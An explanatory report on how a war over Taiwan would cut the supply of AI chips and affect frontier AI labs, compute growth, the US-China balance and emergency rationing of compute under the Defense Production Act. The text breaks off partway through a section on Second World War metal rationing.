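# How a War over Taiwan Would Reshape Frontier AI Development and AI Safety

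## What a Taiwan war means and why AI depends on the island

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, roughly 130 kilometers off the Chinese coast at the closest point. China claims Taiwan as its territory, which Taiwan's government rejects, and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States has no formal diplomatic ties with Taiwan but is its most important backer and weapons supplier, and has left open whether it would fight to defend the island. Taiwan makes most of the chips that train and run the world's strongest AI systems, so a war there would affect AI companies in California fairly quickly, even if AI was not the reason for it.

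Those companies are frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the lab adjusts while training the model on large amounts of text and other data, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

Nearly everything an AI lab does takes computing power, or compute. A large training run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Researchers also need chips for smaller experiments that test which designs and training methods work, and the lab needs them to serve users, whether a chatbot is answering a question or an AI agent is writing software. Many of the same chips can do all of these jobs, so a lab that is short of chips has to decide which job to cut. An early-2026 analysis in Domino Theory, an online magazine,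 projected that xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft would each have at least a million AI chips. A war in Asia would threaten the supply of new chips, but most of those already running in data centers (the installed stock) would keep running.

Some of a lab's work aims to keep its models safe. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Safety testing, done before and after a model's release, checks for dangerous abilities (such as skill at breaking into computer networks), misbehavior, and weak safeguards. This work also needs compute and skilled people, and it takes time that a lab in a hurry may not want to give.

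### How an AI chip gets made

An AI accelerator is a chip, or several chips joined together, that does the large amounts of arithmetic neural networks require. Nvidia, the American company with about 90% of the market, designs its accelerators but does not manufacture them. It sends the designs to TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips for other firms. TSMC's plants ("fabs") print the circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) reports that TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips. TSMC does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan.

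An AI accelerator combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. South Korean companies make most of this memory, although the leading supplier, SK Hynix, has TSMC make the bottom layer of its newest stacks. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into a single unit, usually in Taiwan. TSMC has built fabs in Arizona, but most of the chips they produce still have to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing, and Domino Theory expects this to continue for several years.

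After packaging, manufacturers mount the accelerators on boards and build them into servers. Six Taiwanese companies (Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Inventec and Gigabyte) control more than 90% of the world's AI server production. They are adding assembly lines in the United States and Mexico, but their headquarters and most of their engineers remain in Taiwan.

Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026. A lab that bought its chips from another company would still depend on Taiwan, because TSMC also fabricates AMD's recent accelerators, Google's last three generations of in-house AI chips and Amazon's Trainium 3. OpenAI also went to TSMC for its own first chip, Jalapeño, which it designed with Broadcom.

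Washington has been trying to reduce this dependence. TSMC has committed $165 billion to Arizona, and President Donald Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new plants will matter in time, given shortages of labor and water, and TSMC's own finance chief has said that most leading-edge production will remain in Taiwan. China is also exposed, though less so. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips on the mainland, but Chinese labs still prefer to develop models on Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes.

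### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

"War over Taiwan" can mean a quarantine, a blockade or an invasion, and each would affect the chip supply differently. In a quarantine, China controls shipping selectively. Its coast guard might stop and inspect some vessels and turn back certain cargoes, while Beijing described the operation as law enforcement. In a blockade, the Chinese military closes the island to ships and aircraft. In an invasion, China lands troops to take the main island, probably after heavy missile and air strikes.

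A quarantine could leave chip production largely running. Finished chips are small and valuable enough to ship by air, so the damage would come from delays to incoming chemicals, spare parts and fuel, and from insurers and shipping lines that avoided the island. The severity would depend on what China let through.

A blockade would stop traffic in both directions. It would also threaten the power that fabs need around the clock, since Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel. The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has practiced for this. Domino Theory counts seven major exercises around the island since August 2022. In one of them, Strait Thunder 2025A, the PLA rehearsed boarding inspections and strikes on energy infrastructure. Another drill included an assault on mock liquefied natural gas terminals.

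An invasion would add physical damage and the flight of staff. Even a fab that no missile touched would probably stop, because it depends on hundreds of foreign engineers, on steady deliveries from Western equipment makers and on software updates. "A seized TSMC is a destroyed TSMC," as Domino Theory puts it. Taiwan's friends might also do some of the destroying. Kumar reports that the United States has considered evacuating TSMC's engineers, that a US Army journal carried a proposal to bomb the fabs, and that ASML has put a switch in its lithography machines that can disable them from a distance. So the levels of force differ in how long their effects would last, as well as in how much they would stop. When a blockade lifts, intact factories can restart. After an invasion there may be little left to restart. (The next section estimates the size of the loss.)

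Sources differ on whether China would go to war for the chips. Domino Theory describes a feedback loop in which China's shortage of compute gives Beijing a reason to use its hold over the island before the American lead in AI grows too large. The Council on Foreign Relations disagrees about the motive. Chinese leaders wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed, and Chinese regulators are now weighing a ban on local companies having their advanced chips made at overseas foundries, including TSMC, which would be a strange policy for a government planning to capture TSMC. The Council's argument better explains why a war might start, especially if the fabs could not survive capture. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the war could therefore come for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government has thought hard about what very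 powerful AI would mean.

A war over Taiwan could kill an enormous number of people, and those deaths would be a catastrophe whatever the war did to AI. In one scenario from the German Marshall Fund (2026), an invasion fails after several months of fighting. China loses about 100,000 personnel, Taiwan suffers about 50,000 military and 50,000 civilian casualties, and the United States loses 5,000 service members and 1,000 civilians.

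### How likely a conflict looked at the end of 2026

For years American officials worried about 2027 because they believed that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had told the PLA to be ready to take Taiwan by then. This was a deadline for readiness, but it was often mistaken for a planned date of attack. In their annual threat assessment in March 2026, US intelligence agencies stated that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027. According to Yang's *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan*, the agencies also judged that Beijing prefers to gain the island without force and knows that an amphibious assault would have a high risk of failure.

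By October US officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). An anti-corruption purge had set back the PLA's preparations and left the commission that runs the PLA with only two active members, one of them Xi. Beijing also wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would bring in a friendlier government. One official said 2028 would become "pretty sporty" if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party won again.

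There are reasons to be cautious about this. The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?* relays The Economist's worry that politicized intelligence agencies may have an incentive to play down the threat. The purge is also ambiguous. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defense think tank, thinks an attack is unlikely while the high command is so depleted, but raises the possibility that Xi removed his top general because the general thought an early attack infeasible.

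Forecasters have estimated the risk, and much of the variation in their estimates comes from which events each question counts. The best-known question is casens's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022), on the forecasting site Metaculus. Under its rules, as reproduced by Mantic, China must deploy at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan in order to bring the main island under its rule. A blockade does not count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* include a broader one that counts a blockade or any attack on the main island, but it covers only six months. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic of* (2026) is much narrower and concerns a Chinese landing on the Pratas Islands, a remote Taiwanese outpost. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* tracks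 the price on Polymarket, a betting market that uses real money, and the forum post quotes Manifold, where people mostly bet play money.

| Event | Period | Date of estimate | Probability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | Six months to May 2026 | November 2025 | 1% | RAND Forecasting Initiative |
| Full-scale invasion | By 2028 | November 2025 | 10% | Metaculus, question by casens |
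| Invasion | By the end of 2027 | Undated | 13% | Polymarket, via Orrery |
| Invasion | By the end of 2027 | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 22% | Manifold, via *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* |
| Invasion | Before 2030 | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 37% | Manifold, via the same post |
| Attempted invasion | By 2030 | Undated | 43% | Sentinel, a forecasting group, via Mantic |
| Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | November 2025 | 40% | Metaculus |
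| Taiwan accuses China of landing on the Pratas Islands | Before 2027 | 2026 | 23% | Good Judgment Open |

Estimates of the chance of an invasion before 2028 range from about one in ten to about one in five. The forum post calls Manifold's 22% a bit high and reports a bet made on that basis. The Metaculus and Manifold figures also predate the October report, so an estimate near or below the bottom of the range seems more reasonable for the end of 2026.

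The estimates for the period to 2030 are much higher, around 40%, but less reliable. Sentinel's forecasters ranged from 20% to 70%. The estimates for a blockade and an invasion are also oddly close, given that a blockade is easier and less risky to attempt, probably because different groups answered at different times. Older warnings are another reason for some caution. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* notes that in 2021 the American admiral Phil Davidson saw the threat of an invasion attempt within six years, a period that is now almost over.

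Relations between Washington and Beijing were fairly warm on the surface as 2026 ended. Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists among the results a $30 billion framework for tariff cuts, a promise of better communication on AI risks and a trade truce lasting until January 10, 2027. Yet a US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the day of the Shenzhen meeting, where Xi pressed Trump to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Trump has held back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan since May. According to the Chinese state media account in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), he said in Shenzhen that the United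 States does not support Taiwanese independence. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

### Four things a war could change

People who ask whether a Taiwan war would be good or bad for AI safety often have different effects in mind. One is how fast the most capable AI systems improve. Fewer new chips would almost certainly slow that progress, at least for a while. Another is which country leads. The United States relies heavily on Taiwanese chips, but *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that it might keep much of its advantage in compute, since China would lose access to Nvidia's chips at the same time.

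A war could also change how carefully developers build AI, including how much alignment work they do, how thoroughly they test, and whether outsiders can check the results. If governments came to see AI as a weapon during the war, they might move the work into secret projects with little room for safety research, a concern raised in the same post. Finally, a war could change how people use existing models. Armies could use them to choose targets or plan operations, and Domino Theory warns that AI-assisted command on both sides could speed up decisions until diplomats had hardly any time to act.

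These effects can work against each other. A war might delay very powerful AI by several years and still leave the world less ready for it, if the labs spent those years working in secret for their militaries. It might also barely slow AI development, because the chips already installed kept running, but end the contacts through which American and Chinese scientists discuss safety.

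## How much computing power would be lost, and for how long

A war over Taiwan would cut off most new AI chips, but the chips already installed, most of them in American data centers, would keep running. Unless someone attacked the data centers, labs could keep running their chatbots and even train new models. But they would lose the large increases in computing power they have planned for.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google DeepMind was using 1.6 million of these H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.2 million. One million is enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. But these totals can change quickly. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024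 and again in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the AI chips it makes with Google, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. That is more than OpenAI was using in total nine months earlier.

### A worked example

Suppose the world has 1 unit of AI compute when the war starts, and that this stock has been tripling every year. A year earlier it was 0.33, so the past year's chips added 0.67. Now suppose the war cuts the supply of new chips to a tenth of that, or 0.067 a year, and that 9% of the chips in use fail or go out of service each year. Then:

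next year's stock = 0.91 × this year's stock + 0.067

If the starting stock of compute is 1, it falls to 0.98 after one year and 0.96 after two. In peace it would have tripled twice, to 9. The world therefore ends up with about a ninth of the compute it would have had in peace. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from lost growth, since only 4% of the starting stock is lost.

The example's assumption of tripling is somewhat out of date. It roughly matches an older estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, which had total capacity growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but growth has since slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute in newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock eventually will too. With the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, the past year's chips would account for 0.6 of a current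 stock of 1, and two more years of peace would bring the stock to 6.25.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July paper on supply-chain chokepoints, reports that Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge logic chips (the most advanced processors). Losing that production would leave 8% of supply. The 92% figure comes from 2021 research, before TSMC's Arizona plant began production, so Taiwan's share is probably slightly lower now. The figure also includes phone and laptop processors, and AI companies might get more or less than a proportional share of the remaining supply.

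The 9% retirement rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, which would mean losing much more than 9% a year if the chips' ages were evenly spread, but most of the stock is very new. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. With 2.5-fold annual growth, about 2% of the stock would disappear in the first two years of a war if every chip lasted exactly six years, and about 36% would if every chip lasted exactly three.

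| Assumptions | Stock after two years of war | Stock after two years of peace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original example: threefold growth, supply at 10%, 9% of chips retired yearly | 0.96 | 9 |
| Updated: 2.5-fold growth, supply at 8%, 9% retired yearly | 0.92 | 6.25 |
| Updated, but every chip lasts six years | 1.07 | 6.25 |
| Updated, but every chip lasts three years | 0.74 | 6.25 |
| Updated, but supply only halves | 1.40 | 6.25 |

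The six-year row seems more realistic than the three-year row, because companies replace working chips mainly when better ones are for sale, and in a war there would be few. The last row could describe a long quarantine, which would still leave the world with less than a quarter of the compute it would have had in peace.

The table's peacetime column may be too high. *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 article in the newsletter Stratechery, argues that TSMC has been holding back the AI buildout by investing cautiously. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that customers said their bottleneck was TSMC's silicon, not electricity. The company planned to spend $52–56 billion on new capacity in 2026, about a third more than in 2025, which is much slower growth than 2.5-fold a year. If peacetime growth were going to slow anyway, a war would reduce computing power by less than the table suggests.

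The shortage would begin after a delay, because chips that have already reached customers take time to install. Labs' usable compute would probably rise for some months after the last shipment.

### What better software would add

Researchers keep finding training methods and code that get more out of the same chips, and losing a fab wouldn't stop this algorithmic progress. Multiplying the stock of chips by the improvement in software gives "effective" compute, a convenient measure that counts both.

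Suppose software doubles what each chip can do every year. Effective compute after two years of war would be 0.92 × 4, or about 3.7 times its starting level, compared with 6.25 × 4, or 25 times, after two years of peace. The proportional gap is the same as it was without software gains, but AI still improves during the war. Labs would have reached a 3.7-fold increase in about ten months at the peacetime rate, so in this example two years of war bring about ten months' worth of progress.

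Doubling is a guess, but probably a reasonable one. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so something else contributed a factor of about 1.8. Some of that may have come from features of new chips, such as faster memory, and a war would stop those gains.

Algorithmic progress could also slow down, since researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and experiments need compute. If software improved only 1.5-fold a year during the war, effective compute would reach about 2.1, or five months' worth of peacetime progress. If AI systems did more of the research themselves, on the chips already installed, progress could be faster than in either case. (Whether any such delay would help safety is a separate question, and a later section takes it up.)

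### What factories outside Taiwan could make

The number of finished accelerators depends on whichever of processors, memory or packaging is scarcest. Adding up spare capacity in other countries could therefore overstate how much of Taiwan's output they could replace.

TSMC's plant in Arizona is the obvious place to start replacing lost production, because it already makes advanced processors with TSMC's own methods. But it still depends on Taiwan for packaging, and *Artificial Intelligence* puts TSMC's share of that step worldwide at about 90%. Until enough packaging lines open elsewhere, a war could leave Arizona with good wafers that nobody can turn into accelerators. Production in the United States also often costs over 25% more than in Taiwan, according to SemiWiki, a chip industry site, although AI companies would surely pay that in a war.

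Samsung and Intel are the other candidates. Stratechery considers Intel "in the ballpark" of TSMC but not fully caught up. Both companies have struggled to attract large outside customers, who have good reason to hesitate because getting a chip working on a new manufacturing process takes years. Even if it offered more money, a designer such as Nvidia would still have to find room at a factory that already has commitments, adapt its design to the new process, have new masks made (the stencils for printing circuits), and get through the early months when many chips come out faulty.

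Memory is less exposed because South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, with the American company Micron as a third supplier. In 2026 memory was the scarcer part for some products. TSMC held $1 billion worth of finished iPhone processors while Apple looked for memory to go with them, according to TechSpot's *Tsmc articles*. A war would reverse that, leaving Korean memory without enough processors to go with it, provided that South Korea stayed out of the fighting and continued to receive its own imports.

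American chipmakers also depend on China directly. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that more than 5% of their equipment and materials come from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Losing these supplies could stop a production line if they included a chemical with no substitute. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) concludes that American self-sufficiency in chips is "not realistic," but that mineral reserves and backup suppliers approved in advance could greatly reduce China's leverage. Both take time to set up, so they would help only if they existed before the war.

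This suggests that an estimate of 8–10% of prewar supply might be too high for the first year, when packaging would limit supply, and too low by the third year.

### What the Iran war suggests about a blockade

Events in 2026 provided some evidence about Taiwan's energy supply. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. This disrupted about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas.

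Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026), published during a shaky ceasefire, argued that Taiwan's fabs would probably keep running even if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price of 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, that cost roughly $3 billion, less than 3% of TSMC's revenue. TSMC keeps more than half of its revenue as operating profit, and Nvidia's margins are also high, so power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. If Taiwan had to ration electricity, Epoch AI expected fabs to be the last industrial customers to lose it.

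The argument was similar for helium, which fabs use to cool wafers. The Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, but chipmakers can outbid most other buyers. Epoch AI concluded that an energy shortage would have to be "truly catastrophic, not just severe" to interrupt AI chip production.

A blockade could cut off Taiwan's gas entirely, and TSMC's ability to pay more than other buyers wouldn't help if no tanker could reach the port. Without gas, Taiwan would still have 60–70% of its generating capacity for as long as its other fuels lasted, and TSMC needs only about 8% of the island's electricity. The government could therefore keep the fabs running for a while by cutting off nearly everyone else. It might not want to, since the finished chips couldn't leave the island and hospitals would need the power.

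The Iran analysis is more reassuring about a quarantine. If China turned back some gas tankers but let cargo planes fly, TSMC could probably buy or be allotted the power it needed, and its chips could still be flown out.

### How long a recovery would take

Published estimates of the recovery differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another estimate that world production of microprocessors would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years."

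The 20-month estimate is for rivals to match TSMC's capabilities, which a rival could do in one factory while making only a small fraction of TSMC's volume. Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build in peacetime, and that TSMC's 2026 spending will add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. So 20 months looks too short for a return to prewar output, unless Samsung and Intel could free up a lot of capacity in their existing factories.

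The 15-year estimate seems too pessimistic. It assumes that the world loses Taiwan's whole chip industry, including its engineers and the smaller Taiwanese firms that supply fabs elsewhere. Replacing all of that would cost trillions of dollars, and new factories would have to relearn TSMC's methods without the people who developed them. But Taiwan makes only 18% of the world's semiconductors, despite having 92% of the capacity for the most complex ones, according to ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank. Total production would fall to the level of the early 2000s only if most of the industry outside Taiwan failed too. The estimate also predates AI companies' spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, some of which would presumably go into new fabs.

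Some guesses fall between 20 months and 15 years. An expert in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* warned that one well-placed missile could mean no new iPhones for three years. If the Taiwanese fabs were gone for good, about four to six years to regain prewar output seems more plausible than either extreme. This rough estimate allows two to three years for construction and about as long again for fixing faults and increasing output, and it assumes that ASML and the other equipment makers can keep delivering.

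How long the recovery took would depend heavily on whether TSMC's engineers could leave Taiwan. *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics*, a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers Taiwan's options for its chip industry during an invasion, including destroying the fabs, sabotaging them, and evacuating essential staff. Evacuation would help the rest of the world far more than the other two, because experienced TSMC staff could shorten the slowest part of the recovery in Arizona or Japan.

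After a blockade, the delay might be the length of the blockade plus some months to restart the fabs. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* simulated a crisis over Taiwan with US officials and industry representatives, and found generally "no good short-term options" for dealing with the lost chips.

Even after output returned to its prewar level, it would still be far below what people had expected before the war. If annual sales would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold each year for four years, they would have ended up 39 times higher, though that much growth may never have been possible.

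### The wider economic cost

Bloomberg Economics estimates, in its February update of the best-known projection, that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global GDP (Insurance Journal, 2026). That is more than the damage from the Covid-19 pandemic or the 2007–09 financial crisis.

The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* describes the method behind an earlier version of the estimate, about $10 trillion. Bloomberg's economists represented sanctions and export controls as higher tariffs and other barriers in a model of world trade. They then added a financial shock, estimated from how economies have responded to past jumps in market uncertainty. They said a key uncertainty was how easily Taiwan's missing chips could be replaced. Because the estimate depends on an assumption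 about how bad the chip shortage would be, it can't be used as evidence of the shortage's severity.

Other estimates are in the same range. In the same Tom's Hardware article, the president of a Taiwanese economics institute suggested that global GDP would drop by 6–10%. A confidential 2022 report for the American chip industry, which SemiWiki describes, projected that US output would fall by 11% and China's by more. A 2023 working paper from the US International Trade Commission, which ITIF cites, estimates that a major disruption would raise US logic chip prices by 59%. This average probably understates the problem for AI labs, since it includes simpler chips that other countries also make.

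A depression on this scale would hurt AI companies even if they could still get chips. They rely on borrowed money and paying customers, and both would be harder to find. For the first couple of years, though, a lack of chips would probably limit them more than a lack of money.

### Would the United States or China lose more?

One argument that the United States would lose more than China is that it buys more computing power. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so most of the growth that a war would cancel is American. China could also keep making Huawei's chips at SMIC, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that this production would be hard to stop without bombing the fabs.

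Chinese production is small, but it would matter more if Taiwan's were lost. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory it could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028. Both percentages are relative to what Nvidia would make with access to TSMC. If that output grew 2.5-fold a year, 1% of it in 2028 would be about 6% of what Nvidia made in 2026. A war might cut Nvidia's own production to 8% of its 2026 level, so the two companies would then be adding compute at similar rates.

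China would lose most of its foreign compute at once. Estimates of China's total compute vary with which kinds of foreign access they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million, or 14%, partly because it includes foreign chips that Chinese companies use remotely through cloud services. American cloud companies could close their Chinese customers' accounts in a day. This is one of the few ways a war could take away installed compute as well as new chips.

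Chips already smuggled into China would keep working, but fewer new ones would arrive. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Licensed sales would end, though they had barely begun. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten large Chinese companies in May 2026, but according to Forkast, a trade news site, the deals stalled while the buyers waited for Beijing's permission.

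Epoch AI also estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American one. It traced chips through tables of what each industry buys from the others, so the figure reflects cars and electronics as much as AI. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics & Peace, argues that the United States, Europe, South Korea and Japan would also recover better than China, because they are already investing in advanced chip production and China is behind in it.

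In the stock-and-flow example, the United States starts with 72% of the world's stock of computing power and China with 10%, a ratio of about 7 to 1. If each country retires 9% of its chips a year, the United States gets all the surviving non-Chinese supply of new chips, and China adds only what Huawei makes at its 2026 rate, the ratio after two years is about 6 to 1. If the United States got no new chips, it would be between 5 and 6 to 1. Even if Huawei somehow doubled its output every year, the American lead would still be about 4 to 1.

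The United States would lose much more of the compute it was about to get than China would, and its lead over China would grow far more slowly. But it would keep most of that lead for at least the first two years, because the chips behind it are already in data centers. The effect of a longer war is harder to predict. It would depend on whether America and its allies could replace TSMC before China could make enough memory, and on whether the fabs on both sides survived. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* raises the possibility that China disables American fabs with cyberattacks and the United States retaliates against Chinese ones. If neither country could make new chips, the United States would have the advantage because it has the larger stock.

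## Who would get the remaining chips

A war over Taiwan would increase demand for the chips already in American data centers. The armed forces would need compute for intelligence analysis and planning, and companies would need more to keep out Chinese hackers. The labs and their customers would want at least as much as before. Hardly any new chips would be arriving, so extra compute for one user would have to come from another.

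If the government did nothing, the remaining chips would be rationed by price. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would charge more until demand fell to what they could supply. Rationing by price is quick and needs no plan, but it favors whoever can pay the most, which might be an advertising company rather than a hospital.

The government could also give priority to particular orders. If the Navy urgently needed 10,000 accelerators, a cloud company would serve the Navy first and sell the rest at the market price. Under this approach, nobody decides how much compute the military should have in total or what should happen to everyone else.

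In an emergency allocation, officials estimate the total supply of chips and divide it among uses, giving each a fixed amount regardless of what buyers could pay. The US Defense Production Act allows both priority orders and allocation.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration run the Korean War economy (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Title I contains the power to compel companies, which covers priority orders, forced acceptance of contracts, and allocation (Rozenshtein, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, 2026).

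Under the Act, a federal agency can put a priority rating on a contract, making it a rated order that the supplier has to fill before any unrated order. Ratings have two levels, DO and the higher DX, and within a level the order with the earliest delivery date goes first. The supplier also passes the rating on to its own suppliers. If the Air Force placed a rated order for cloud computing with Microsoft, Microsoft would have to serve the Air Force before its commercial customers, and those customers couldn't sue over the delay. Agencies use rated orders routinely. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's note to contractors, cites a government count of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from 2018 to 2024.

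The government can also make a company accept a contract it doesn't want. By default, the regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, but a cloud company could hardly say that about ordinary computing time. (Using the Act to change an AI model or its terms of use is a harder legal question, which a later section covers.)

The allocation power is much broader. The president can divide up "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. This probably covers compute, since a chip is a material, rented computing time is a service and a data center is a facility. The Commerce Department's regulations provide for three kinds of allocation order:

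- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet.
- A directive tells a company to do something, or to stop doing it.
- An allotment caps how much of a resource a particular use can have.

Commerce could, for example, make Amazon hold back 15% of its accelerators for the military and cap the compute that goes to generating videos.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out two findings the president would first have to make: that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't be met any other way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The first finding would be easy to make after the loss of Taiwan's fabs, but the second might be harder early in a war, when the military could probably get what it needed with rated orders.

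Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites. The main exception is the Covid-19 pandemic, when the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I's broader powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. The government therefore has wide authority to ration compute, but few officials with experience of rationing.

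### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress extended them to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. On September 2, Trump signed a stopgap funding law that had passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A section of that law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the Act's expiry to December 11, 2026.

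So in early December the Act was days away from another lapse. Government funding ran out on the same date, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that members of Congress expected another stopgap, lasting until February or March. It would prevent the lapse only if it also extended the Act, as the September law did.

If the powers lapsed, companies would still have to carry out existing rated contracts and would keep their protection from lawsuits, but agencies could not issue new rated contracts, according to Haynes Boone. The Act was out of force from October 1990 to August 1991, which includes all of the fighting in the Gulf War. The Pentagon used other laws to place priority orders, but those laws cover military supply and would be a poor basis for dividing up civilian compute. In a war with China, Congress would probably restore the Act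 quickly. It passed the original Act only about ten weeks after the Korean War began.

A reform bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the powers to September 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) proposed attaching the reform to the annual defense bill. The House passed the defense bill 216–212 in July, but it was not yet law in early August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The reform would make little difference in a war over Taiwan, because the president could declare a national emergency.

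Trump has used the Defense Production Act several times in 2026, but not to ration anything. In June he invoked it to let weapons makers form voluntary agreements about munitions shortages (Reuters, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains*, 2026). On October 22 he said his administration would use it to spend $150 million on raising gasoline and diesel production, though experts were skeptical (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026). Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for now using the Act to subsidize favored industries. Subsidies are also poor practice for rationing, because they don't require the government to deny anyone supplies.

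### How the United States rationed metal in the Second World War

The best American precedent for rationing chips is the Controlled Materials Plan, which divided up steel, copper and aluminum starting in 1943. The government adopted it because a system of priority ratings had failed.

Under that earlier system, the Army and Navy gave their contracts ratings from A-1 down to A-10, and suppliers filled the highest-rated orders first. Every procurement officer wanted the top rating, and so many contracts got it that officials had to split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. In 1942 they added an AA series above all of these, but soon too many contracts had AA ratings as well.

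Ratings inflated this way because a rating gave an order a place in line without limiting the number of orders in line. If mills could make 100 tons of steel and top-rated orders came to 150, a top rating no longer guaranteed delivery. A shipyard might get its steel but not the copper it needed to finish the ship, leaving the steel unused.

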